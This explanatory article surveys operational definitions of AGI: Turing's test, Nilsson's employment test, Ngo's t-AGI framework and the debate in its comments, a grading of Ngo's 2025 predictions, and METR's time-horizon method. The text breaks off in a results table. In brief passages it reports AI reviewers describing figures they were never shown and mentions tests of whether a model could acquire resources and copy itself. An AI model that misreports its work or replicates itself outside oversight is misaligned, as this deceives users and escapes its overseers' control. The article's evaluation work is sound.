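# Operational definitions of artificial general intelligence: task length, breadth, economic value, copies and compute

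## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. That sentence is not enough to test a system, because it leaves out conditions such as which tasks count, which humans to compare against, how often the system may fail and how much hardware it may use. Two people who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it is AGI because they have different conditions in mind. An operational definition states the conditions in advance, as a test that a given system passes or fails.

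### Where the term came from and who needs a test

The term "AGI" spread from a book title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him and who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (Goertzel learned some years later that a Maryland researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.) "General" distinguished the goal from narrow systems such as chess programs. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and the term does not specify how general a system must be to count as AGI.

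Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions but still lacks essential faculties by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. In his view, AGI arrived with these language models. Someone who also requires a high level of ability would date AGI later.

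A good deal of money for OpenAI and Microsoft depended on when AGI arrived. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would lapse once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the later versions of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economically valuable work, which was too vague to apply easily in a contract. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that the two companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel did so. Six months later,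 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies.

Forecasters also need a test, since a predicted date means little until everyone agrees on the event. Section 1535 of the defence act that the US Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could enable AGI, with a report due by 31 January 2027. The section's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), cover "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but omit AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses a description from IBM, in which AGI can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". "Any"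 is a much harder standard than "most", so committee members who adopted different standards would be forecasting different events.

Public claims about AGI are even less precise. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), which no observation could refute.

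### The parts of the test

Take a single piece of work, a legal opinion. An employer wants to know whether a clause that forbids a departing engineer to join a competitor would stand up in court, and a lawyer researches the point and writes five pages of advice. Before anyone can declare that an AI system does this as well as humans do, a tester has to fix:

- the set of tasks
- the humans on the other side
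- the share of those humans, and of the tasks, that the system must beat
- how reliably it must do so
- the time each side gets
- the tools each side may use
- the resources the AI may consume: compute, money and copies of itself

It is easy to choose the wrong tasks without noticing. A lawyer's job, for example, includes getting the facts out of a nervous client as well as writing the opinion. Existing exams are convenient stand-ins, but Ernest Davis warns in a chapter for the OECD that they can mislead, because they were designed to tell humans apart or to judge whether a human was fit for something. A bar exam need not check whether a candidate would notice that page three of a contract is missing, since practically everyone who can pass would notice, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a machine that passes.

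The humans an AI is compared with may be adults in general, members of a profession, or its best specialists. Their measured performance is the human baseline, which is often unreliable. Wei et al. (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 such baselines and found shortcomings in their methods. In a companion paper, *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, they argue that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between humans and AI, although developers often call their models "super-human".

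"Beats most humans at most tasks" contains two thresholds, one for people and one for tasks, and a writer who gives a number for one may forget to give one for the other. Neither threshold covers reliability. A system that writes ninety excellent legal opinions and ten that cite non-existent judgments may do better on average than a mediocre lawyer who never invents a judgment, but few firms would let it work unsupervised.

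A definition of AGI has to set separate time limits for the lawyer and the machine. Giving the lawyer more time makes the test harder for the machine, which is the basis of the definition called t-AGI, while giving the machine more time makes the test easier. The definition also has to specify which tools each can use, since both the lawyer and the machine would do worse without access to case law.

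People most often leave out resources when they define AGI. Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer whom Musser also interviewed, would make them central. In his view, a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. A machine could therefore win every comparison on quality and still not be truly intelligent by his standard.

### Compute, tokens, copies and agents

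A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A five-page opinion is about 3,000 tokens. Compute is the amount of arithmetic involved, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as single additions or multiplications. Training compute is the total number of operations developers use to set the parameters. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the number the finished model uses on a task.

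A rule of thumb connects these quantities. To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. During training the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which costs roughly another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, that makes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the model then writes 50,000 tokens of notes, drafts and final text for one legal opinion. That takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁴ = 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the training run used as much arithmetic as 600 million opinions. (In many models only some of the parameters take part in each token, and N then counts only those.)

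Compute is concrete enough to specify in a contract. Under Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI said these were well above the scale of the leading models of the time.

Developers pay for training once, but users can choose how much inference compute to use for each task. With more compute, the model can write longer notes before it answers, or produce fifty drafts and have a second program pick the best. Quality usually rises with inference compute, up to a point, so a model's score on legal opinions depends on how much compute it uses.

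A trained model is a file that its owner can load onto many machines at once. Each running instance is a copy. A firm with a model that does legal work well can run as many copies as its hardware allows, on different cases or all on the same one, whereas it has to train each human lawyer separately.

An agent is a model that works towards a goal in steps. For example, it searches a database, reads the result, chooses the next action and continues until it finishes. The harness, which some writers call scaffolding, is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The same model can do better or worse in a different harness, so a score applies to the model and harness together. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, lists scaffolding design among the extra considerations in testing agents, along with the agents' reliability and the configuration of the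 sandbox, the closed-off computer environment in which an agent works.

### One legal opinion, several verdicts

An invented example shows how much the test conditions matter. Twenty lawyers in general practice and one AI system each answer 100 questions about employment contracts. They all have a legal database and one working day per question, and the system may spend $20 on compute. Graders rank the answers to each question without knowing who wrote them, and the system wins a question if it ranks above at least half of the lawyers. It needs 80 wins to pass, and it gets 85. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

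| Condition changed | From | To | Questions won | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 85 | Pass |
| Task | Write the opinion | Interview the client, then write it | 60 | Fail |
| Humans | General practitioners | Employment-law specialists | 45 | Fail |
| Share of people to beat | Half | Nine in ten | 50 | Fail |
| Reliability | 80 wins needed | 95 wins needed | 85 | Fail |
| Time for the lawyers | One day | Two weeks | 55 | Fail |
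| Tools for the system | Legal database | None | 40 | Fail |
| Compute budget | $20 | $1 | 70 | Fail |

Every row describes the same model. A developer could accurately cite the first row to claim that AI now writes better opinions than lawyers, and a critic could just as accurately cite any other row to deny it.

Conditions can also offset each other. With a budget of $2,000 per question, enough for a hundred copies to each draft an opinion and one more to pick the best, the system might win 82 questions against the specialists who defeated it before. A law firm that charges $5,000 for the advice may count that as beating specialists, but someone who wants to know how capable one copy is may not. Further testing will not settle this, because they disagree about what the test is for. Testers can still fix the conditions before they see the scores.

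A definition of AGI repeats this exercise over a whole range of tasks, so it also has to specify what share of them the system must be able to do. A system that fails at legal opinions can still meet a definition that requires "most tasks", but not one that requires "any task".

### What Turing and Nilsson fixed

Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the two correctly after five minutes of questioning. His prediction therefore specified a kind of judge,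 an error rate, a time limit and the computer's storage capacity.

Those figures are part of a forecast, though. Turing never stipulated how long the game should last or how many rounds a machine should play, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Others chose their own numbers. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes the likely conditions for the $100,000 Loebner Prize. A program would have had to fool half the judges in thirty minutes of free conversation and also interpret audio-visual input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the empirical question of whether a machine reaches such figures from the conceptual question of whether reaching them would show intelligence. An operational definition can answer only the empirical question.

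Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, focused on the tasks. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his 2005 employment test, which requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do and measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do "acceptably". The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so his test covers much more than cognitive tasks. He later required only the ability to automate the jobs, not to do them, because many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway.

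MIRI suggested completing the test with a standard list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, but admitted that this is a bit unfair because probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams. Even then, Nilsson's wording would set no limit on time or hardware. A program that needed a data centre to answer one office's telephone would pass on the same terms as one that ran on a laptop, unless the employer took "acceptably" to cover the cost of electricity.

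## Matching experts who have limited time

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, based his definition on a time limit for the human experts, which Nilsson's test lacks. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a t-AGI as a system that does better than most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t per task. A 1-hour AGI would have to write a better legal opinion than most lawyers could in an hour, make a better diagnosis than most doctors could in an hour, and so on across most kinds of mental work. Every system has some t, which is longer for better systems. Ngo prefers this to a single threshold because asking whether a system is AGI makes less sense as AI gets closer to human ability.

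### The definition and what follows from it

Here the thresholds for people and for tasks are both majorities, one inside the other. Let S(x) be the quality of the system's work on task x, and let H(e, x, t) be the quality of what expert e produces on the same task in time t. If "most" means more than half, a system is a t-AGI when:

*for more than half of all cognitive tasks x, S(x) > H(e, x, t) for more than half of the experts e at that task.*

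The definition limits the human experts' time to t but sets no limit on the system's time. Ngo confirms in the comments under his post that he is comparing what AIs can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a limited time. He also sets aside how much compute the system uses and how many copies of it run. A system that took a week to write each legal opinion could therefore still be a 1-hour AGI, though it would be too slow for urgent work.

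Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run roughly this kind of contest with a two-hour exam for applicants to performance engineering jobs, which involve making its software run faster. Data Phoenix reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored higher than any human candidate. According to The Decoder, the model did this by exploring several solutions in parallel and picking the best, and without that it only tied with the strongest human. Both results are well above "most experts" at t = 2 hours, but on only one of the thousands of tasks that a t-AGI would face.

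A system that passes for one t also passes for every shorter one, as long as the tasks stay the same. Extra time never hurts an expert, who can always stop early and hand in what they have. So if t′ is shorter than t, then H(e, x, t′) ≤ H(e, x, t), and a system that beats an expert's work after time t also beats their work after t′. The system therefore wins at least as many comparisons at t′ as at t, and a single number, the longest t at which it passes, can describe it.

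Ngo's examples, though, use different tasks for different time limits. Nobody can found a company in one second, so any system would win the 1-second contest on that task. Testing a 1-second AGI only on things that people can do in a second is more natural, but then each t has its own list of tasks and the proof fails. Suppose a list of 100 tasks has 20 that take experts a minute and 80 that take them an hour. A system that beats the experts on 5 of the short tasks and 60 of the long ones wins 65 of the 100, which makes it a 1-hour AGI. But it wins only 5 of the 20 short tasks, so it isn't a 1-minute AGI if it is tested on those alone.

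Real systems have gaps like this. Epoch AI, a research institute, pointed out in 2025 that AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. But the best systems at the time scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks on which people score about 73% and take a median of 112 seconds per task.

### From one second to one year

Ngo gives examples for six values of t:

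| Time for the expert | Tasks on which the system has to win |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Trivia, recognising objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, knowing what happens if you push a string |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text or video, common-sense reasoning, looking up a fact, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, diagnoses, legal opinions, therapy, online errands, learning the rules of a new game |
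| 1 day | Insightful essays, business negotiations, new apps, scientific experiments, reviews of scientific papers, getting good at new software |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, becoming proficient in a new field, writing an operating system, scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

He compares the system with experts because laypeople have little experience of most tasks. For example, it isn't clear what beating "most humans" at chess would mean, since most humans barely play. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. The explainer *What is the t-AGI framework?* rated the systems of spring 2025 as 1-minute AGIs that were close to being 1-hour AGIs. Both judgements are informal, since nobody had tested the systems against experts on a sample of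 all cognitive tasks.

The list stops at a year even though some projects take much longer. Andrew Wiles, for example, worked on Fermat's last theorem for about seven years. Ngo answers that people can almost always split such projects into subtasks that don't require knowledge of the whole project, although he grants that such knowledge often helps.

Applied to very short tasks, this argument implies that a system that could do every 1-second task could in principle do the entire economy's work, since every job is a sequence of seconds. Epoch AI calls that conclusion absurd, because splitting up the work makes each piece depend on context from the others and makes it hard to tell which piece caused a failure. Ngo's version uses much larger pieces. A year is long enough to learn a good deal about the project a piece belongs to, which no one can do in a second. His claim therefore depends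 on very few projects having parts that take more than a year to understand and carry out. That seems plausible for building a bridge and less so for the deepest parts of mathematics.

It also matters how we count tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand separate 1-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried. If we count this way, a ten-year project that splits cleanly into year-long parts is a set of one-year tasks. Ngo's "basically everything" is then nearly true by definition, and the interesting cases are the projects that don't split.

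### Groups of people

A t-AGI only has to beat most experts, so the definition so far doesn't describe a system that outperforms all of humanity. Part of the range is covered by raising t. Ngo expects the first system that matches experts who have 100 hours to be far better than any human at tasks that take one hour. To go further he adds a second number. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t:

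*S(x) > H(G, x, t) for every group G of n people.*

He doesn't say whether this has to hold on all tasks or, as before, on most. But beating "any" experts is a much stronger requirement than beating "most" of them. A (1 hour, 1)-AGI has to beat the best person in the world at a 1-hour task, while a 1-hour AGI only has to beat the typical expert. The explainer loses this difference by describing a (t,n)-AGI as beating "a group of n human experts" on "some set of cognitive tasks". A system could meet that description by beating one weak team at a few tasks the system was good at.

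Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that outperforms all of humanity cooperating for a year. One reader objected that 8 billion people can't work on one task for a year and asked how anyone would measure it, but nobody answered. The test is impossible to run, but the definition still puts superintelligence on the same scale as a program that answers trivia questions. Smaller values of n are testable, since a tester could, for example, hire five engineers for a week.

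### Why Ngo chose time

Ngo ranks tasks by length, rather than by how much knowledge or creativity they require, because he thinks coherence, keeping many actions directed at one goal, is very hard. He argues that humans still struggle with it even though evolution presumably selected strongly for it.

Long tasks are also difficult for language models because a model is most reliable in situations that resemble its training examples. As it works, the consequences of its earlier choices, including its mistakes, accumulate, and its situation looks less and less like anything in the training data. For example, a single question about a contract resembles questions in the training data, but after three weeks of negotiating that contract, the model may be in a situation that no example resembles.

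Training on long tasks could fix this, but it is expensive. Each attempt uses more compute, and it also takes more time in the real world, so developers collect less data. If tasks run at human speed, a model working around the clock can finish about 700 hour-long tasks in a month, and learn from 700 results. With month-long tasks it gets one. (Ngo also mentions that current model designs may be bad at long tasks, but he puts little weight on this because he expects fixes.)

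Readers challenged two of these reasons. One doubted that our ancestors needed to stay coherent for more than a day. Another replied that they had to plan months ahead to choose where to live and hunt. The first reader then answered that evolution may have worked for a very long time on lasting attachments and habits, but for only about 50,000 years on abstract, many-step projects. That distinction seems logically sound to me, whether or not the prehistory is right. If the prehistory is right, humans' difficulty with such projects is weak evidence that machines will find them hard.

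The other challenge came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, who doubted that a model needs much practice at long tasks to become good at them. He expected developers to manage with training mostly on shorter tasks, plus a little on longer ones. He guessed that this would take around 10²⁹ FLOP, and thought people who expected lots of long training had something like 10³⁶ in mind, ten million times as much. The compute estimate therefore depends heavily on how well skills carry over from short tasks to long ones.

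### Expertise that takes months to build

In the longest exchange under the post, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, could answer in one second questions about string theory that were far beyond any AI of 2023. A chess grandmaster with one second per move would also easily beat GPT-4. Taken literally, the definition counts these as 1-second tasks, even though the experts took years to build the ability to do them.

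His other example comes from his own work helping to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two he had built up a large set of concepts specific to that device, and if someone suggested a less powerful laser, he could immediately list the consequences. Byrnes thinks the important ability is building up those concepts, and that the quick answers are only its product. He therefore suggests that the human should start out knowing only things that are written many times on the internet. Better still, we could rank tasks by how long a person who had read the entire internet would need to train for them.

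Ngo replied that training time is a poor measure, because a new graduate could do many things without training that the AI of 2023 could not, such as playing a long video game to the end or spending a month planning an event. He said that if the task in the lidar example is to spend a month on new lidar research, it's a 1-month task and requires a 1-month AGI, but if the task is to answer questions about the device that this expert has been studying, the comparison is unfair.

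I think this answers the objection to the definition, because the months of study count towards t and the quick answer is no longer a 1-second task. But someone still has to decide which learning counts, since every expert has years of earlier learning that Ngo doesn't count. METR had to decide this when it timed people on its own tasks. Its human testers have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the particular project, so a 2-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. That time includes learning about the project but not earlier professional training. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time.

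Byrnes's second suggestion was to ask the expert to pose a question that no AI could answer, and then to answer it. Ngo replied that one could just as well ask an AI for a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes called the time limit cheating, because GPT-4 wouldn't solve the string theory problem in a thousand years. Ngo answered, correctly, that limiting only the humans was the whole point of his framework. But this doesn't address Byrnes's other point, that people who want to do science or make money choose for themselves which questions to pursue. A test that gives both sides the same task leaves out that choice, unless the task is as open-ended as "found a startup".

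The remaining disagreement was empirical. Byrnes expected AI to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, a task that would take a person a month, but he thought a month of original lidar research was "forever beyond LLMs" (large language models) without new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to do so over a shorter period than one would otherwise think. He added that a summary an expert had spent a month on would itself contain a rich set of new concepts, so AI would take longer to beat it.

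Results in mathematics have since counted against Byrnes's prediction. By August 2026, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. Byrnes could reply that the newer training methods behind these agents are the breakthrough he said was necessary. That would make his prediction consistent with the results, but much less informative about what language models can become.

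### New professions, uneven systems and vague thresholds

Another reader pointed out that some tasks, such as becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch, take longer than a year because they consist of learning. An AI that could do every existing profession but couldn't learn new ones would still leave work for humans as new professions appeared. Ngo didn't reply to this comment.

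Ngo's examples partly answer this. A 1-day AGI has to get good at new games and new software, and a 1-month AGI has to become proficient in new fields. But the definition only requires success on "most tasks," so a system could fail every task that involves learning and still pass on the rest. Ngo's answer to the time needed to prove Fermat's last theorem was to split up the work. That doesn't help much with surgery, because ten people who have each done one year of medical school can't together do a surgeon's job.

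In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument about how companies train their models. The companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel notes that humans don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argues that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they weren't.

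Tasks that are newer than the model's training data would test this directly, and games are an easy source of them. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave a 20% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play the card game Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player with 50 hours of practice. It specified the sequel because a model could have memorised more about the original. By August, agents with software built for the game had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one, well short of the target. Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, perhaps as long as a ten-year-old would need, but that game is more than twenty years old and has many guides online. The objection therefore still applies to any version of t-AGI that only samples existing work.

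A different reader liked the idea for a single task but asked how to classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. Each task has a longest time that experts can be given with the system still beating most of them, and under the definition the system's overall t is roughly the median of these times. If the times for five tasks are one second, one minute, one hour, one month and one year, the system is a 1-hour AGI. So is a system whose times are 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 minutes. An employer would find these two systems very different, but t alone doesn't distinguish them.

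The spread is large in practice. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons, the task lengths at which a system is predicted to succeed half the time. This measure differs from Ngo's t, because a system can succeed at a task without beating anyone. As of March 2025, the horizon for using a computer through its screen or web pages was about 50 times shorter than for other domains, such as software and maths contests. METR mentions poor tools as one possible reason, since OSWorld traces three-quarters of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A system's median therefore depends on how many tasks on the list involve a mouse. One commenter suggested asking a language model to generate the list by a fixed procedure, which would at least stop testers from choosing tasks to suit their conclusion.

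The last group of complaints was about whether a system has to be at the 50th percentile of experts or the 99th, and on how many tests. Another reader answered that "most" puts both at 50%, which is the natural reading. Ngo doubts that the exact expert threshold makes much difference. That may be true for forecasting, if AI passes quickly from the level of the typical expert to that of the best one. The threshold matters more when judging one system at one time, and the 50% reading doesn't settle who counts as an expert. In the invented contest over employment contracts, the AI won a majority against general practitioners but not against specialists.

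### The predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo used the framework, along with a good deal of intuition, to make ten predictions about what neural networks would do by the end of 2025, each with a probability above 50%. He also listed four things he expected the best humans would still do better.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Human-level situational awareness | No verdict |
| Better multi-step plans than any human | Plausible but untested |
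| Better than most peer reviewers | Right on helpfulness, disputed on catching errors |
| Design, code and distribute whole apps | Nearly right for simple apps |
| Beat any human at any 10-minute computer task | Wrong |
| Award-winning stories and publishable 50,000-word books | Not shown |
| Coherent 5-minute films | Probably wrong |
| Pass the 2023 tests of autonomous replication | No verdict |
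| 5% of US adults report repeated romantic or sexual interactions with a chat AI, 1% a strong attachment | No verdict |
| Clear examples of emergent cooperation | No verdict |
| Humans still better at novels | Right |
| Humans still better at pursuing plans over several days | Right |
| Humans still better at scientific breakthroughs | Right for 2025 |
| Humans still better at typical manual labour | Right |

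Peer review is the task with the best evidence. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, lists two tests that Ngo had proposed. Senior reviewers could rate anonymous reviews for helpfulness, or someone could test whether an AI review or a human one makes it easier for people to spot a known flaw in a paper.

AI did well on helpfulness. In autumn 2025 AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in its main review one AI review, for less than $1 per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,834 survey responses from authors and reviewers, who rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, but they were also more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain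 errors of their own. The respondents had chosen to take part, and they knew which reviews came from the AI, so this wasn't the anonymous test that Ngo had in mind.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The top-rated reviewer is a much higher standard than "most peer reviewers". But the researchers told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms per paper, while the humans averaged almost nine, and a reviewer who lists only their best points will have a better average. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human.

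The evidence is worse for AI when the task is to detect known flaws. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been shown. The market's creator planned to resolve the question at 50% if Ngo thought AI had passed only one of the two tests, which seems about right.

The prediction about computer tasks failed. "Any human on any computer task" that takes ten minutes is a strict standard, and at the end of 2025 AI had barely reached the human average on tasks that mostly take less time than that. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), an agent running GPT-5 completed 62.6% of OSWorld tasks. A mixture of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a program choosing the best of ten attempts, completed 72.6%, just above the human score of 72.36%. On a revised version of the benchmark,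 OpenAI reports 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026. *OpenComputer* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 still failed to complete nearly a third of a different set of desktop tasks.

These two results fit the framework poorly. Ngo lists reviewing a scientific paper as a 1-day task, so ten minutes of clicking through menus should have been easier for AI, but it was harder. Task length predicts difficulty fairly well within one kind of work, but it can be misleading when comparing different kinds, such as reviewing papers and using spreadsheets.

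Ngo's prediction about plans is harder to score. He explained that he meant beating any individual across a wide range of fields, such as all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey, rather than the best specialist in each. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, according to The Next Web (2026). No single human could do that across 44 occupations, which supports his prediction. But the test covers many kinds of work besides planning, and he predicted that the plans would be effective, which someone would have to carry them out to check.

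The evidence on apps and creative work is thinner. By August 2026, the online store Steam was selling simple story games whose makers advertised them as almost entirely AI-made, though Planned Obsolescence suspects that most took more human effort than one prompt. Planned Obsolescence also looked for a 4-minute video with two characters and a somewhat coherent plot, made from a one-paragraph prompt, but found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Ngo didn't require a single prompt, so a film that a person assembled from many AI clips might count. For books, *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* cites *Death of an Author*, a 2023 novella supposedly more than 95% written by ChatGPT. New Scientist called it "not awful", which is well short of award-winning.

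Four of the predictions lack a usable test. Ngo sets no threshold for human-level situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of what it is and how its actions affect the world. The replication tests, which checked whether a model could acquire resources and copy itself, date from the release of GPT-4, and the team that ran them has since become METR and moved on to other tasks. Ngo also predicted cooperation between AIs "without any multi-agent training", which outsiders can't verify unless developers disclose how they trained the models. Checking the romance figures would require a representative poll that asked his two questions.

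His cautious predictions did better than his bold ones. Similarly, *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores other people's forecasts for the year, found that most overestimated AI, though it notes that people who make striking forecasts tend to be optimists. As for plans that last several days, METR estimated that GPT-5, a leading model of August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. A year later, Planned Obsolescence still couldn't say whether an AI agent had organised a child's birthday party for twenty guests from start to finish, and thought a wedding for a hundred was clearly out of reach. AI progressed faster on scientific breakthroughs. In 2025, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but all failed its hardest problem. In July 2026 several had perfect scores, and by then AI agents were settling open problems in mathematics.

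## Measuring task length

METR's time horizon is the closest thing to Ngo's t that anyone has measured. METR times people on a fixed set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and works out each agent's horizon from the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduces the method and mentions Ngo's proposal among earlier work.

### From stopwatch to curve

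The 2025 study used 170 tasks, which took people from about a second to around 30 hours. They include identifying which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds), looking up a fact on Wikipedia (1 minute), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).

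To measure how long each task takes, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gave them the same environment as the AI agents, and paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the other testers. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5. METR's own staff did the very short tasks, on which the timer stopped when they chose an answer. The researchers estimated times for 21 tasks that lacked a usable human time.

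The AI agents attempt each task several times, about eight in the original study and six now. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as how fast a piece of code runs, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve for each agent. Let t be the length of a task and p the probability that the agent succeeds at it. METR assumes that

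*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)*

and lets a computer find the values of h and β that best match the runs. (Kwa and colleagues write this as a logistic function of β × (log h − log t), which comes to the same thing.) When t = h, the fraction is 1/2 whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks, 50% on 1-hour tasks and 20% on 4-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Each fourfold increase in length divides the odds by four, so β = 1, and the 50% success rate at 1 hour gives h = 60 minutes. For an 8-hour task, the formula gives a success rate of 60/(60 + 480), or 11%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which p = 0.8, which is h/4^(1/β) in general and 15 minutes here. An agent with the same h but β = 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of less than 4 minutes,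 so two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability on shorter tasks.

### From an hour to a working week

The best model in the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Across 13 models released since 2019, the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any single horizon. If the suite contains easy tasks, every model's horizon goes up by a similar factor, so the doubling time stays about the same.

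The researchers also read through failed runs to see what had improved. Of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's o1, a year newer, failed this way in 2 of 32 cases. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, but o1 was failing on harder tasks, since it had solved the easier ones.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the suite with one of 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The new tasks changed the results for individual models, in some cases by more than half:

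| Model | Horizon on the first suite (minutes) | Horizon on the new suite (minutes) | 95% interval on the new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
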